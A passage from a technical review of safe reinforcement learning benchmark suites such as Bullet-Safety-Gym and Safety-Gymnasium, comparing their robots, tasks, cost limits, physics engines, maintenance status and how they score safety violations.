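The lab also used the suite to run a competition for the 2022 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems. According to the organisers' page, *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, 36 teams registered and nine reached the final phase. A Crazyflie had to fly through a series of gates without hitting anything. The harder simulated levels placed the gates and obstacles at random, adding some of the clutter that the original tasks lacked. The controller learned a gate's exact position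 only when the Crazyflie was within half a metre of it.

Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real*, report the points for four simulated levels and the real flights. Teams earned points for fast flights without violations, and separately for using little data and computing time. Added up by category, they look like this:

| Team | Safe, fast flight | Data and computing time | Total |
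|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H2 won despite earning the fewest points for safe, fast flight, and it did best with the real drone. Time spent on learning counted against a team, so a controller that learned nothing had an advantage. Participants rated the competition's relevance to learning at 3.1 out of 5, and one wrote that the scenarios were not diverse enough to require learning. The competition was therefore a better test of moving from simulation to hardware than of safe learning.

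USTC's controller was too slow for the real drone and lagged a few seconds behind its simulated version. In 2023, all eight teams in a graduate course at Toronto moved their path planners to real drones with less trouble. In repeated flights with five of these planners, the real path differed from the simulated one by about 9 cm on average, but drones crashed on some fast routes that had worked in simulation.

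### Maintenance up to 2026

Unlike Safety Gym, the suite has been kept up to date, though it has had some version problems. Munich's *Autonomous Drone Racing Project Course* used the competition version and told students to stay with Python 3.8, because any other Python version caused serious trouble on the real drones. According to the installation notes by Yuan and colleagues, the main version now runs on Python 3.10, includes a three-dimensional quadrotor and depends on Gymnasium instead of Gym. Ji and colleagues' comparison, which marks the suite as lacking the Gymnasium interface, is therefore probably out of date.

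Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change on 1 May 2025 and did not list the project as archived. Researchers still cite the suite, for example in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026).

The lab's newer simulator is *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, June 2026), a much faster program for drones that computes about 700 million steps per second on a consumer graphics processor. The team threw a real drone into the air and trained a policy from scratch in 0.38 seconds, in time to stabilise it before it hit the ground. Crazyflow also supplies its physics as CasADi expressions, so model-based controllers can still use the equations.

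## Bullet-Safety-Gym and the use of a free physics engine

Bullet-Safety-Gym, by Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich, puts tasks from several papers into one code base with a common interface. Most of its tasks already existed, whereas Yuan and colleagues designed new ones for safe-control-gym. In a technical report of January 2022, Gronauer complains that most researchers still tested safe learning algorithms on environments they had made themselves. Ray and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2019, so Safety Gym had evidently not solved the problem.

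Gronauer's second aim was to avoid proprietary software. This aim was justified when Gronauer created the project's repository on 1 March 2021, more than seven months before DeepMind made MuJoCo free. It had largely lost its force by the time the report came out, as Gronauer concedes in a footnote. Someone starting the same project a year later could have stayed with MuJoCo and kept the original robots.

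### What changes with the engine

PyBullet is a Python module for Bullet, a free, open-source physics engine. OpenAI had turned to Bullet years earlier because many Gym users objected to paying for a MuJoCo licence. For its Roboschool project, OpenAI rebuilt eight MuJoCo tasks in Bullet and re-tuned them to make the motion more realistic.

A task is hard to copy exactly from one physics engine to another because engines handle contact differently. At each short time step, an engine computes the forces between bodies that touch. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so a foot sinks slightly into the floor before the floor pushes back fully. Bullet's standard method treats bodies as rigid and corrects the contact forces one at a time, in repeated passes, until they are roughly consistent. The same ant given the same commands may therefore slip more in one engine than in the other and run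 at a different speed. In a task that rewards speed, this changes the return even if the reward formula stays the same.

The time step also matters. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) explains that shorter steps make a simulation more stable but take more computing time, and that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting instabilities. An agent might learn to gain speed from a numerical error that occurs in only one of the engines. The same paper warns that designers can easily make a task much easier or harder than they intended.

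A designer who changes engines also has to rebuild the robots and adjust their masses, friction and motors until they move sensibly. Dividing each return by TRPO's, as Gronauer does, doesn't fully correct for the resulting differences.

### Four robots and four tasks

| Robot | Body | Commands | Numbers describing the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A sphere that moves freely on the floor | 2, for the force that pushes it | 7 |
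| Car | Four wheels, modelled on MIT's RaceCar | 2, for wheel speed and steering angle | 7 |
| Drone | A quadrotor, modelled on the AscTec Hummingbird | 4, one for each rotor's speed | 17 |
| Ant | A torso and four legs | 8, one for the torque at each joint | 33 |

Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have a robot called Car, but the two steer differently. Safety Gym's Car has two driven wheels and turns by running them at different speeds, while Bullet-Safety-Gym's steers like a road car. Ball is the simplest robot in Bullet-Safety-Gym, as Point is in Safety Gym, but Ball can move sideways without turning first, which makes obstacles easier to avoid.

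Each robot can do each of the four tasks, which gives 16 environments with names such as SafetyCarGather-v0. Circle and Gather come from the CPO paper, Reach from Safety Gym's Goal task, and Run from *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019). Unlike Safety Gym, the suite has no difficulty levels.

A builder program assembles each environment from a robot, a task and obstacles, and it shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, much as in Safety Gym. The robot always observes its own body. Depending on the task, it also gets laser readings, as in Gather, and information such as the distance to the goal.

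### Reach

Reach has the same moving goal and the same two kinds of reward as Safety Gym's Goal. Obstacles lie in the way. Some are solid and produce cost when the robot collides with them. Others also produce cost, but the robot can pass through them.

The cost limit is 10 per episode for the ball, the car and the drone, and 25 for the ant. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, the ball may be unsafe for 4% of its 250 steps, the car and the drone for 2% of their 500, and the ant for 2.5% of its 1,000. This is about as strict as the 2.5% that Ray and colleagues allow in Safety Gym. TRPO, which ignores cost, is unsafe for only 5% to 14% of the steps.

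### Run and its early overshoot

In Run, the robot earns reward for running along an avenue between two boundaries. It can cross the boundaries without a collision, but it incurs cost when it does so or when it exceeds a speed limit, which differs between robots.

Only the speed limit clearly comes from Chow and colleagues, whose HalfCheetah-Safe task rewards a two-legged robot for running and gives a cost of 1 for every step at a speed above 1. Their other simulated locomotion tasks are versions of circle and gather, and none has an avenue. Gronauer seems to have added the boundaries and replaced the robot. Gronauer's version is also stricter. Chow and colleagues set a cost limit of 50 per 200-step episode, which would allow speeding a quarter of the time if the total is undiscounted. Gronauer's limit of 25 allows the ball to be unsafe for 10% of its episode and the ant for 2.5%.

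Gronauer warns that agents in Run can go far over the cost limit after only a few policy updates. This can happen because running fast produces both the reward and the cost. An untrained robot barely moves and incurs almost no cost. The agent first learns to go faster, and nothing discourages this while the robot is slow. When its usual speed is 90% of the speed limit, its cost is close to 0. If the next few updates raise that speed to 110%, the robot exceeds the speed limit and incurs a cost at almost every step.

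A speeding robot keeps speeding until it brakes, whereas a robot that hits an obstacle in Reach soon leaves it behind. If the ball takes 25 steps to reach the speed limit and never slows down, it incurs a cost of 225 in an episode of 250 steps, nine times the allowed amount. This fits well with Gronauer's results for TRPO, which is unsafe for 92% to 97% of the steps at the end of training with all four robots.

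This is difficult for a Lagrangian method, because its penalty weight starts to rise only after the cost has jumped. CPO reacts at once, but it can change the policy only a little per update, so it may need several updates to get back under the limit. Primal-dual optimization, one of the two Lagrangian methods that Gronauer tested, still exceeded the limit at the end of training with every robot except the ant.

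Run also has no safe detour, so a robot has to slow down for most of the episode, whereas in Reach it can steer around an obstacle and still collect nearly the full reward. In Run, the best constrained agents with the ball, the car and the drone earned only about a quarter to a third of TRPO's return.

### Safety only at the end of training

Gronauer trains each agent for a set number of rounds, gradually reducing the randomness in its commands to zero. The evaluation counts only the cost of the final policy, run without randomness. In BallRun, where training takes 3.2 million steps, the robot could exceed the speed limit during most of them without affecting its evaluation.

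The argument for this rule is that many robots learn in simulation first, where a crash breaks nothing and the agent can learn from it. The owner of a real robot cares whether the policy is safe when it is deployed, so counting earlier crashes would penalise an algorithm for harmless mistakes.

This is convincing for a robot that stops learning once it leaves the simulator. But Chow and colleagues, from whom Gronauer took Run, point out that researchers often put half-trained policies on a real robot to collect more data, and then every violation during training matters. Their algorithms aim to keep each intermediate policy safe, which cannot improve their score in Gronauer's evaluation.

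A policy that is safe in simulation may also be unsafe on a real robot. Chow and colleagues put a policy trained in simulation on a real wheeled robot, which drove through an office and avoided people. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. Several of Gronauer's agents finish with costs at 97% to 100% of the limit, so a small difference like this between simulation and reality could put them over it.

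Turning off the randomness can rule out the best policy. Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy sometimes has to choose at random, as in the example of the robot with two routes, whereas a policy without randomness makes the same choice every time it starts from the same position. However, gradually reducing the randomness makes the final policy's behaviour more predictable, and Gronauer found that the gradual reduction was crucial for meeting the limits.

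Gronauer acknowledges that the rule does not cover safety during training. None of the five algorithms avoided violations throughout training, and Gronauer concludes that methods of this type may be unsuitable for robots that learn in the real world. The software still returns a cost at every step, so other researchers can measure safety during training.

### The archive notice and Liu's fork

Gronauer stopped developing the suite less than 18 months after the technical report. The repository last changed on 7 July 2023, and its notice marks it as "Archive" and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. Neither fully replaces it, because Safety-Gymnasium has no gather task and safe-control-gym applies its constraints at every step instead of to an episode's total.

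People who install Gronauer's suite from the Python Package Index now get a fork maintained by Zuxin Liu of Carnegie Mellon University. Liu adapted it first to Gym 0.26 and later to Gymnasium, and kept separate branches for older training programs. The fork still returns the cost in the `info` dictionary, so Gymnasium's standard wrappers should work without changes.

The fork also changed the drone's version of Gronauer's Run task. According to the release notes, Liu set the frame skip, the number of physics steps for which the simulator repeats each command, to 2 to make training more stable. If the earlier value was 4, for example, a drone flying at the same speed now covers half the distance between commands, and an episode with the same number of commands lasts half as long in simulated time. Like zifanwu's fixed-layout task, the changed environment kept its old name, SafetyDroneRun-v0.

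### Eight tasks become datasets

The suite is still used mainly for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded episodes. This avoids the unsafe exploration that Gronauer left out of the evaluation, but someone still has to record the episodes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded them in simulation for the DSRL collection. They trained constrained algorithms under different cost limits, then removed near-duplicate episodes to keep a wide range of returns and costs.

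Eight of the DSRL datasets, with 14,498 episodes in total, come from Bullet-Safety-Gym and cover Run and Circle for all four robots. Gather would have been a poor fit because researchers usually test on DSRL with cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, and even agents trained with TRPO touch at most about one bomb per episode. Low costs don't explain why Reach is missing, since TRPO's costs there range from 26 to 104.

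A table in *GAS* (2026) shows that the episodes are also much shorter than Gronauer's. The percentages below are the share of steps allowed to be unsafe if each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

| Task | Steps in 2022 | Steps in DSRL | Share allowed in 2022 (limit 25) | Share allowed in DSRL (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 250 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| CarRun | 500 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| DroneRun | 500 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
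| AntRun | 1,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 5% |
| BallCircle | 250 | 200 | 10% | 5% |
| CarCircle | 500 | 300 | 5% | 3.3% |
| DroneCircle | 500 | 300 | 5% | 3.3% |
| AntCircle | 1,000 | 500 | 2.5% | 2% |

In Run, a limit of 10 is as strict as Gronauer's 25 for three robots and more lenient for the ant, even though it looks much stricter. A limit of 40 is hardly a constraint in some tasks. In CarRun, the highest cost of any recorded episode is 40, so an agent that copied any recording would stay within the limit.

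Researchers were still using these datasets in late 2026. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new method on all eight with a cost limit of 10, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also uses Run and Circle. The tasks are still hard enough to test current methods. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), only two of five methods kept their average cost on the Bullet tasks within the limit.

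DroneRun results need particular care because zero cost may mean either careful flight or hardly any flight. Episodes in this dataset can end early, and a drone that crashes soon after take-off has little time to break the speed limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trains agents to imitate recorded episodes after using various filters to remove those that seem unsafe. On DroneRun, every filter reduced the cost to zero, but the return fell from 383 without a filter to 160 with a standard one and 42 with the paper's own.

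DSRL has also changed how people see the suite. Following its GitHub instructions installs Bullet-Safety-Gym automatically, so many researchers probably never visit Gronauer's repository. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the suite as having two primary tasks, Circle and Run, although the installed package still includes Gather and Reach.

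## Safety-Gymnasium as the replacement for Safety Gym

Gronauer's archive notice refers users to two other suites, and Safety-Gymnasium is the one that continues Safety Gym. A group at Peking University created its repository on 27 January 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*, and published twelve releases in under seven months. Ji and colleagues presented the suite at NeurIPS that year. They say in a footnote that they don't mean to attack Safety Gym, which inspired their work.

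| | Taken from Safety Gym | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Point, Car, Doggo | Racecar, Ant, standard MuJoCo walkers and swimmers, a pair of robot hands |
| Tasks | Goal, Button, Push | Circle, running under a speed limit, camera tasks, multi-agent tasks, throwing and catching |
| Sources of cost | Hazards, vases, pillars, gremlins | Boundaries, speed limits, joint limits |

The official MuJoCo library lets users install the suite with one command. Ji and colleagues report that the suite also renders images twice as fast as Safety Gym on an ordinary processor. This helps people who train agents on camera images or record videos, but it doesn't speed up training for agents that steer by lidar, because they don't need rendered images.

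The new suite is also easier to extend. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *About Safe RL*, the developers split every environment into separate modules for the robot, the task and the objects, and a task takes no more than 100 lines of code on average. An example in Ji and colleagues' installation notes sets the episode length to 500 steps, adds two apples to the floor and leaves a space for the user's reward function. The program calculates the cost from the objects automatically. The suite has no gather task, but a user could probably rebuild the 2017 version from this example by adding bombs.

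### Why PointGoal1 is a different test in each suite

PointGoal1 has the same goal and kinds of obstacle in Safety-Gymnasium as in Safety Gym, but the Point robot is steadier because Ji and colleagues retuned it. A robot's mass, friction and motors determine how it responds to the agent's commands. With too little damping, it can overshoot the intended direction, correct itself and overshoot again.

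Suppose a trained agent steers a path 5 cm from the edge of each hazard, and the robot's centre swings 7 cm to either side of that path. The centre will sometimes enter a hazard. If this happens on 4 steps per hazard and the robot passes ten hazards in an episode, the cost is 40, over the usual limit of 25. A robot that swings only 3 cm can follow the same path at a cost of 0. The agent would fail the test in one suite and pass it in the other, although it had learned to steer equally well in both.

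A steadier robot also lets the agent pass closer to hazards and reach more goals per episode, so the retuning can affect both return and cost. Dividing an agent's return by PPO's return on the same robot removes part of the difference but does not adjust the cost. Measuring the whole effect would require training the same algorithm on the old and new models with everything else unchanged.

Safety Gym uses the full name Safexp-PointGoal1-v0, while Safety-Gymnasium uses SafetyPointGoal1-v0. Researchers tend to shorten both to PointGoal1, as Ji and colleagues do in their tables, so readers have to check which suite a paper used.

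### Racecar and Ant

Racecar steers like a road car and follows the same MIT design as the Car in Bullet-Safety-Gym. It can't turn on the spot, so it may have to reverse to reach a goal beside it. The Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks all work with Racecar, Ant and the three older robots.

Racecar does not follow Safety Gym's rule that all commands run from −1 to 1. Its speed command runs from −20 to 20 and its steering command from −0.785 to 0.785, which is 45° in radians. A training program that sends numbers between −1 and 1 without rescaling them would never use more than 5% of the car's speed range, but it could still turn the wheels fully. The car would move slowly in tight circles, which a researcher could mistake for a fault in the algorithm.

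### A speed limit at half of PPO's speed

The velocity tasks use six standard MuJoCo robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d. The robot earns reward for running or swimming forwards and incurs cost for going too fast. For a robot that can move in two directions on the ground, Ji and colleagues define the speed and the cost as

$$v=\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\,,\qquad c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v>v_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

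The ant's speed limit is 2.6222. If it moves forwards at 2.0 and sideways at 1.8, its speed is 2.69 and the step has a cost of 1. If it reduces the sideways motion to 1.0, its speed is 2.24 and the cost is 0. Sideways motion uses up part of the limit without moving the ant forwards, so the ant does best to run straight. For the swimmer, only speed along the x-axis counts, because it has to swing from side to side to move at all.

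Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* explains how the developers chose the limits. They trained PPO for a million steps, measured the highest speed it reached, and set the limit at half of that. This gives each robot a limit that fits its body. But the result depends on how well one algorithm happened to learn, and the limits changed considerably between the first and second versions of the tasks:

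| Robot | First limit | Current limit | Current limit relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | 198% |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | 102% |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | 60% |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | 137% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | 111% |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | 471% |

The swimmer's speed limit is now almost five times as high as before, while the humanoid's is 40% lower. The developers changed the suffix of the task names from v0 to v1 at the same time, so readers can tell old scores from new ones.

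Speed limits were common in this field before 2023. Chow and colleagues, for example, used one in 2019. The rule that sets the limit at half of PPO's speed seems to come from a 2020 paper by Zhang, Vuong and Ross on FOCOPS, a constrained algorithm that Ji and colleagues also tested. In the FOCOPS paper, the cost of a step was the speed itself, and the limit applied to the total cost. This would explain a contradiction in the Safety-Gymnasium paper, where the main text gives the speed as the cost and the appendix gives the 0-or-1 rule.

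The two rules encourage different behaviour. If the cost is the speed itself, every increase in speed adds to the total. Under the 0-or-1 rule, a step slightly over the limit adds the same cost as a step at full speed. An agent that may speed for 25 steps per episode therefore has a reason to go as fast as it can during those steps.

Ji and colleagues write that there was no official library for tasks that limit an agent's speed. Researchers calculated the cost themselves from the simulator's speed readings, so the calculation could differ slightly between papers. A shared version with fixed limits is an improvement, even if the limits are somewhat arbitrary.

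Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks return the standard MuJoCo robots to the same empty ground in every episode, a setup Ray and colleagues had tried to get away from. Ji and colleagues found negligible differences in reward between the constrained algorithms on these tasks and much clearer ones on the randomised navigation tasks. The velocity tasks are therefore useful for checking that an algorithm works at all, but not for ranking algorithms.

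Ji and colleagues also describe a Run task, in which the robot starts in a random direction at a set speed and has to cross the map. It sounds similar to Run in Bullet-Safety-Gym. But the task they describe is missing from both the table of supported environments in the installation notes and the 54 environments named on the Safety-Gymnasium project site.

### Camera tasks

Safety Gym's camera images showed plain geometric shapes. Ji and colleagues built more realistic scenes and gave the agent colour images of them, with or without the distance to each point.

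Three of the tasks move Goal, Button and Push to a construction site. In BuildingPush, for instance, the robot must move a box to marked places while staying out of restricted areas and, at the highest level, avoiding fuel drums. In Race, the robot drives to a goal without driving onto the grass or hitting roadside objects. FormulaOne, added in version 1.1.0 according to Ecosyste.ms, takes place on a racetrack with barriers and fences, and the robot starts from one of seven checkpoints.

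The camera-based tasks have much the same rules as the older tasks but are harder for the agent. Pseudo-lidar separates objects by type in advance, whereas an agent with a camera has to learn from the reward and cost which parts of the image matter. It also can't see behind itself, so it needs memory to avoid reversing into a fuel drum it has just passed, an ability the lidar tasks hardly test.

The paper's evaluation covers 40 navigation environments (five robots, four tasks and two levels), six single-agent velocity environments and eight multi-agent ones. None of these 54 environments is a camera task, so the paper has no scores to compare with a new method's results on camera tasks such as FormulaOne. According to the installation notes, the developers were still checking the camera tasks against standard algorithms.

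### Several agents in one body

In most of the multi-agent tasks, several agents share one robot and each controls some of its joints. The ant, for example, has one version in which one agent moves the front legs and another the back legs, and one in which four agents control one leg each. Ji and colleagues took this idea from an earlier multi-agent version of the MuJoCo tasks and added the speed limit.

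All agents get the same reward, but in the mathematical model each has its own costs and limits. This creates a problem that a single agent doesn't have. Suppose the front-leg agent has learned to keep the ant just under the speed limit. If the back-leg agent then learns to push harder, the ant breaks the limit even though the front legs move as before. Both agents now have a reason to slow down, and if both do, the ant becomes slower than it needs to be.

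Users can divide a robot in other ways, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent*, the developers set speed limits by experiment for only eight typical divisions. The suite also has MultiGoal tasks for separate Point or Ant robots. Version 1.2.0 added a robot called FreightFranka, whose tasks are closing a drawer and moving objects. The developers modelled its scenario on automated warehouses.

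### A finger with half its range

The hand tasks run in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. Two robot hands, each with 20 controllable joints, have to pass an object between them. The object drops near the right hand, which has to throw it because the other hand is out of reach. In the simpler of the two tasks, the agent receives 398 numbers and sends 40 commands at every step, compared with 60 numbers and two commands for the Point robot in PointGoal1.

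The reward is

$$r=e^{-0.2(\alpha d_p+d_r)} ,$$

where d_p is the object's distance from its target, d_r measures how far it is from the right orientation, and α sets how much distance matters compared with orientation. The reward is 1 when the object is exactly in place. When the combined error in brackets is 5, it falls to 0.37.

The cost concerns the right use of a forefinger. One of its joints moves the finger from side to side and can turn 20° either way. In the version called Safety Joint, it should stay within 10°:

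$$c=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } -10^\circ\le\theta\le 10^\circ\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A step has a cost of 0 when the joint is at 9° and a cost of 1 when it is at 11° or −18°. The joint can physically move past 10°, just as a robot can enter a hazard. The allowed angles cover half of the joint's range, so a joint that spent equal time at every angle would incur a cost on half of all steps.

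A stricter version, Safety Finger, also limits two joints that bend the finger. Each can move from 0° to 90° but should stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. The safe range for each of the three joints is half its full range, so one eighth of their possible combinations are safe. If 0° means a straight joint, a fully extended forefinger counts as unsafe. This probably makes throwing harder, because a hand normally opens to let go of an object.

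These limits resemble real engineering rules more than a coloured patch on the floor does, because people who operate robot hands have to protect the joints. But the paper's evaluation leaves out both the hand tasks and the camera tasks.

### SafePO's 16 algorithms

Ji and colleagues released the suite with a library of algorithms called Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO). They advertise 16 algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, but six of them ignore cost and are included for comparison.

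| | Ignore cost | Adjust a penalty weight | Compute or project a constrained update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | PG, NPG, TRPO, PPO | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPPO-PID | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP |
| Several agents | MAPPO, HAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |

PG is the basic method of making successful commands more likely, and NPG refines it. PCPO first improves the policy while ignoring cost, then moves it back to the nearest policy that should satisfy the limit. FOCOPS and CUP have a similar aim but use simpler mathematics that needs less computation per update.

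CPPO-PID tackles the late reaction of the penalty weight in Lagrangian methods. An ordinary Lagrangian method in effect adds up past violations. CPPO-PID borrows a standard controller from engineering that also considers the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. Suppose the limit is 25 and the average cost in three successive batches is 25, 35 and 45. The current violation is 20, past and present violations add up to 30, and the latest change is 10. With SafePO's settings and the textbook formula, the weight is

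$$0.10\times 20+0.01\times 30+0.01\times 10=2.4 .$$

Most of this weight comes from the current violation. If the cost returns to 25 in the next batch, that part disappears at once and the weight drops to about 0.1. An ordinary Lagrangian method would keep the weight it had built up, which might make the agent overcautious.

The developers put each algorithm in its own file, so a reader can follow it without searching through a large framework. They also compared their code line by line with well-known implementations and checked its scores against those of OpenAI's and Gronauer's versions. These checks matter because two implementations of the same algorithm can behave quite differently. If researchers run a new algorithm in their own code and compare it with older scores from someone else's paper, they can't tell whether the algorithm or the implementation made the difference.

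Researchers who use a shared library can also end up adopting its default settings. SafePO, for example, starts the penalty weight for single agents at 0.001, so the cost has almost no influence at the beginning of training. Ji and colleagues explain that a higher starting value would make early exploration safer but could prevent the agent from learning the task. Researchers who care about accidents during training should check whether this default suits their work.

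### No people and no real robots

The two main limits Ji and colleagues name are that they tested everything in simulation and that the results may not carry over to complex real applications. They suggest transferring trained policies to physical robots as future work. The developers of safe-control-gym had by then flown real drones with their controllers, though in much simpler surroundings than a floor full of obstacles.

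The suite also lacks constraints that centre on people, which Ji and colleagues consider essential where humans and AI systems work together. This gap is considerable because Ray and colleagues studied safe exploration in 2019 mainly with robots that learn around people in mind. Four years later, gremlins were still the closest equivalent to people in the navigation tasks, and they don't react to the robot.

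### The state of the suite in 2026

The newest release on GitHub is version 1.2.0 of 22 August 2023, and Ecosyste.ms still listed no later release in 2026. Ji and colleagues put version 1.2.1 on the Python Package Index two days after version 1.2.0, and it was still the latest version there in late 2024. The code has changed a little since those releases. RepositoryStats counted 70 changes to the main version by February 2025, the last of them nine months earlier. The group's GitHub page, PKU-Alignment, shows an update on 4 December 2025.

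Meanwhile the software around the suite has moved on:

| Software | Safety-Gymnasium | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 2.3.0 | 4.0.1, November 2026 |
| Gymnasium | 0.26.3 or 0.28.1 | 1.3.0, April 2026 |
| Python | 3.8 to 3.10 | 3.11 or later for current MuJoCo |

Gymnasium has two entries because the suite's dependency list gives version 0.26.3, while its release notes record a move to 0.28.1 in 2023. Both versions are well behind the Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026).

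The last row is the most awkward because the suite's instructions rule out Python 3.11, while Google DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026) requires at least that version. Users who follow both requirements cannot use Safety-Gymnasium and current MuJoCo in the same Python installation. Ji and colleagues had listed access to the latest MuJoCo features as an advantage over Safety Gym, and had blamed some of Safety Gym's errors on an outdated version of NumPy.

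Installation has other problems. According to the notes, versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 are too large for the Python Package Index, so users who want the newest camera and hand tasks should download the suite from GitHub. But the index lists versions 1.2.0 and 1.2.1, so the notes are probably out of date. The recommended fix for being unable to render images on a server is to install extra graphics libraries and change a setting, much as Safety Gym's users had to.

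The number of unresolved issues on GitHub grew from 4 in February 2025 to 12 in March 2026. That is far fewer than mujoco-py's 427, but the increase suggests that nobody is working through them regularly. PKU-Alignment has shifted its focus to other work. It now describes itself as a team that works on language models, and its newer projects include SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to robots that follow written instructions using camera images.

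Safety-Gymnasium is ageing in some of the same ways as Safety Gym, but the consequences are milder. Unlike mujoco-py, the official MuJoCo library doesn't have to compile on each user's computer, so version 2.3.0 should keep working in a separate installation with an old version of Python. The suite's instructions recommend such an installation with Python 3.8. Google DeepMind also still develops MuJoCo, so a volunteer could update the suite without first replacing the physics library.

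Staying with the old versions also keeps the 2023 scores comparable with new ones. If a move to MuJoCo 4 changed the robots' motion, the developers would have to rename the tasks and retrain the standard algorithms, which is a lot of work for a group that has moved on to other projects.

Researchers are still interested in Safety-Gymnasium. Its GitHub repository had 427 stars, which work like bookmarks, in February 2025, and 571 stars and 81 forks by July 2026, according to PKU-Alignment. Safety Gym also remained popular after OpenAI stopped maintaining it, so popularity alone does not ensure that the software will keep working.

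### GUARD and the GPU rewrites

GUARD, which Weiye Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, is more an alternative to Safety-Gymnasium than a successor. Both build on Safety Gym's way of combining a robot, a task and unsafe elements, and both come with their own collection of algorithms. GUARD's robots include arms and a drone, so it needs unsafe areas in the air as well as on the floor.

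The newer projects mainly try to make training faster. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the physics runs on an ordinary processor, which can simulate only a limited number of robots at once. CRAX uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, to simulate many robots in parallel. Tomilin and colleagues report training up to 200 times as fast as on comparable suites. At that rate, a ten-hour run would take three minutes, so researchers could repeat an experiment enough times to tell a real improvement from luck.

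CRAX adapts some of Safety-Gymnasium's tasks, but its scores are not comparable with the older ones because both the tasks and the physics software have changed. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained algorithms and found that none was best across all tasks. They also found that learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved, so this kind of task, which Ji and colleagues added without baseline scores, is among the hardest.

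mjx-safety-gym, the GPU version of OpenAI's original suite, is much less complete. According to its page on PyPI, it has only the Goal task so far, and its developers haven't tested its camera support. It can't yet replace either suite, though it may be enough for someone who wants to try an idea on a point robot among hazards before running the full set of tasks.

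## How each suite reports, limits and scores cost

The suites differ in where the program reports the cost of an unsafe step, how large the total cost may get, and how to weigh cost against reward in the published score. Some of these differences can reverse a ranking.

### Where the program puts the cost

Ray and colleagues put Safety Gym's total cost in the `info` dictionary that `step` returns. A general-purpose algorithm such as PPO needs only the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag, so it runs on Safety Gym without changes and ignores the cost. This is convenient for training an unconstrained baseline, but a constrained algorithm also trains without an error message if its programmer forgets to read the cost.

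The training framework ALF needs its own adapter for this. The adapter takes the cost from the dictionary, negates it and returns it in a list with the task reward and a signal for reaching the goal. An algorithm must then accept several rewards at once.

Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as the third of six values, directly after the reward. A constrained algorithm can read it there directly, but a standard PPO program written for Gymnasium's five values stops with an error. Ji and colleagues supply one adapter that moves the cost into the info dictionary and another that moves it back, so users can apply standard Gymnasium tools in between. They also offer each environment under a second name, such as SafetyPointGoal1Gymnasium-v0, which returns the usual five values. *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a library of constrained algorithms, lists the same six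 values.

A separate value is probably the better design for software meant to measure cost, because a researcher can deal with an error message in a few minutes, while an ignored cost can spoil a whole experiment.

The two suites also seem to add up costs differently. In Safety Gym's benchmark environments, an unsafe step has a total cost of 1 however many violations occur. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks as the sum of the separate violations. A robot that stands in a hazard while touching a gremlin would then incur a cost of 2. With a limit of 25, it would exceed the limit after 13 such steps in Safety-Gymnasium and after 26 in Safety Gym.

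### How 25 became the usual limit

| Experiments | Total that the limit applies to | Limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, 2017 | Discounted | 5 or 10 for circle, 0.1 or 0.2 for gather | 15 to 1,000 |
| Safety Gym, 2019 | Undiscounted | 25 | 1,000 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022 | Undiscounted | 25 for circle and run, 10 or 25 for reach, 0.2 for gather | 250 to 1,000 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, 2023 | Undiscounted | 25 | 1,000 in most tasks |

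safe-control-gym is missing from the table because its constraints apply at every step, so it needs no limit on a total.

Achiam and colleagues chose a cost limit for each combination of robot and task. The humanoid's limit of 10 was about twice as lenient as Safety Gym's 25, despite being lower, because it applied to discounted cost.

Ray and colleagues let users choose Safety Gym's cost limit. They list their own limit of 25 among the training settings, alongside batch sizes and neural network size.

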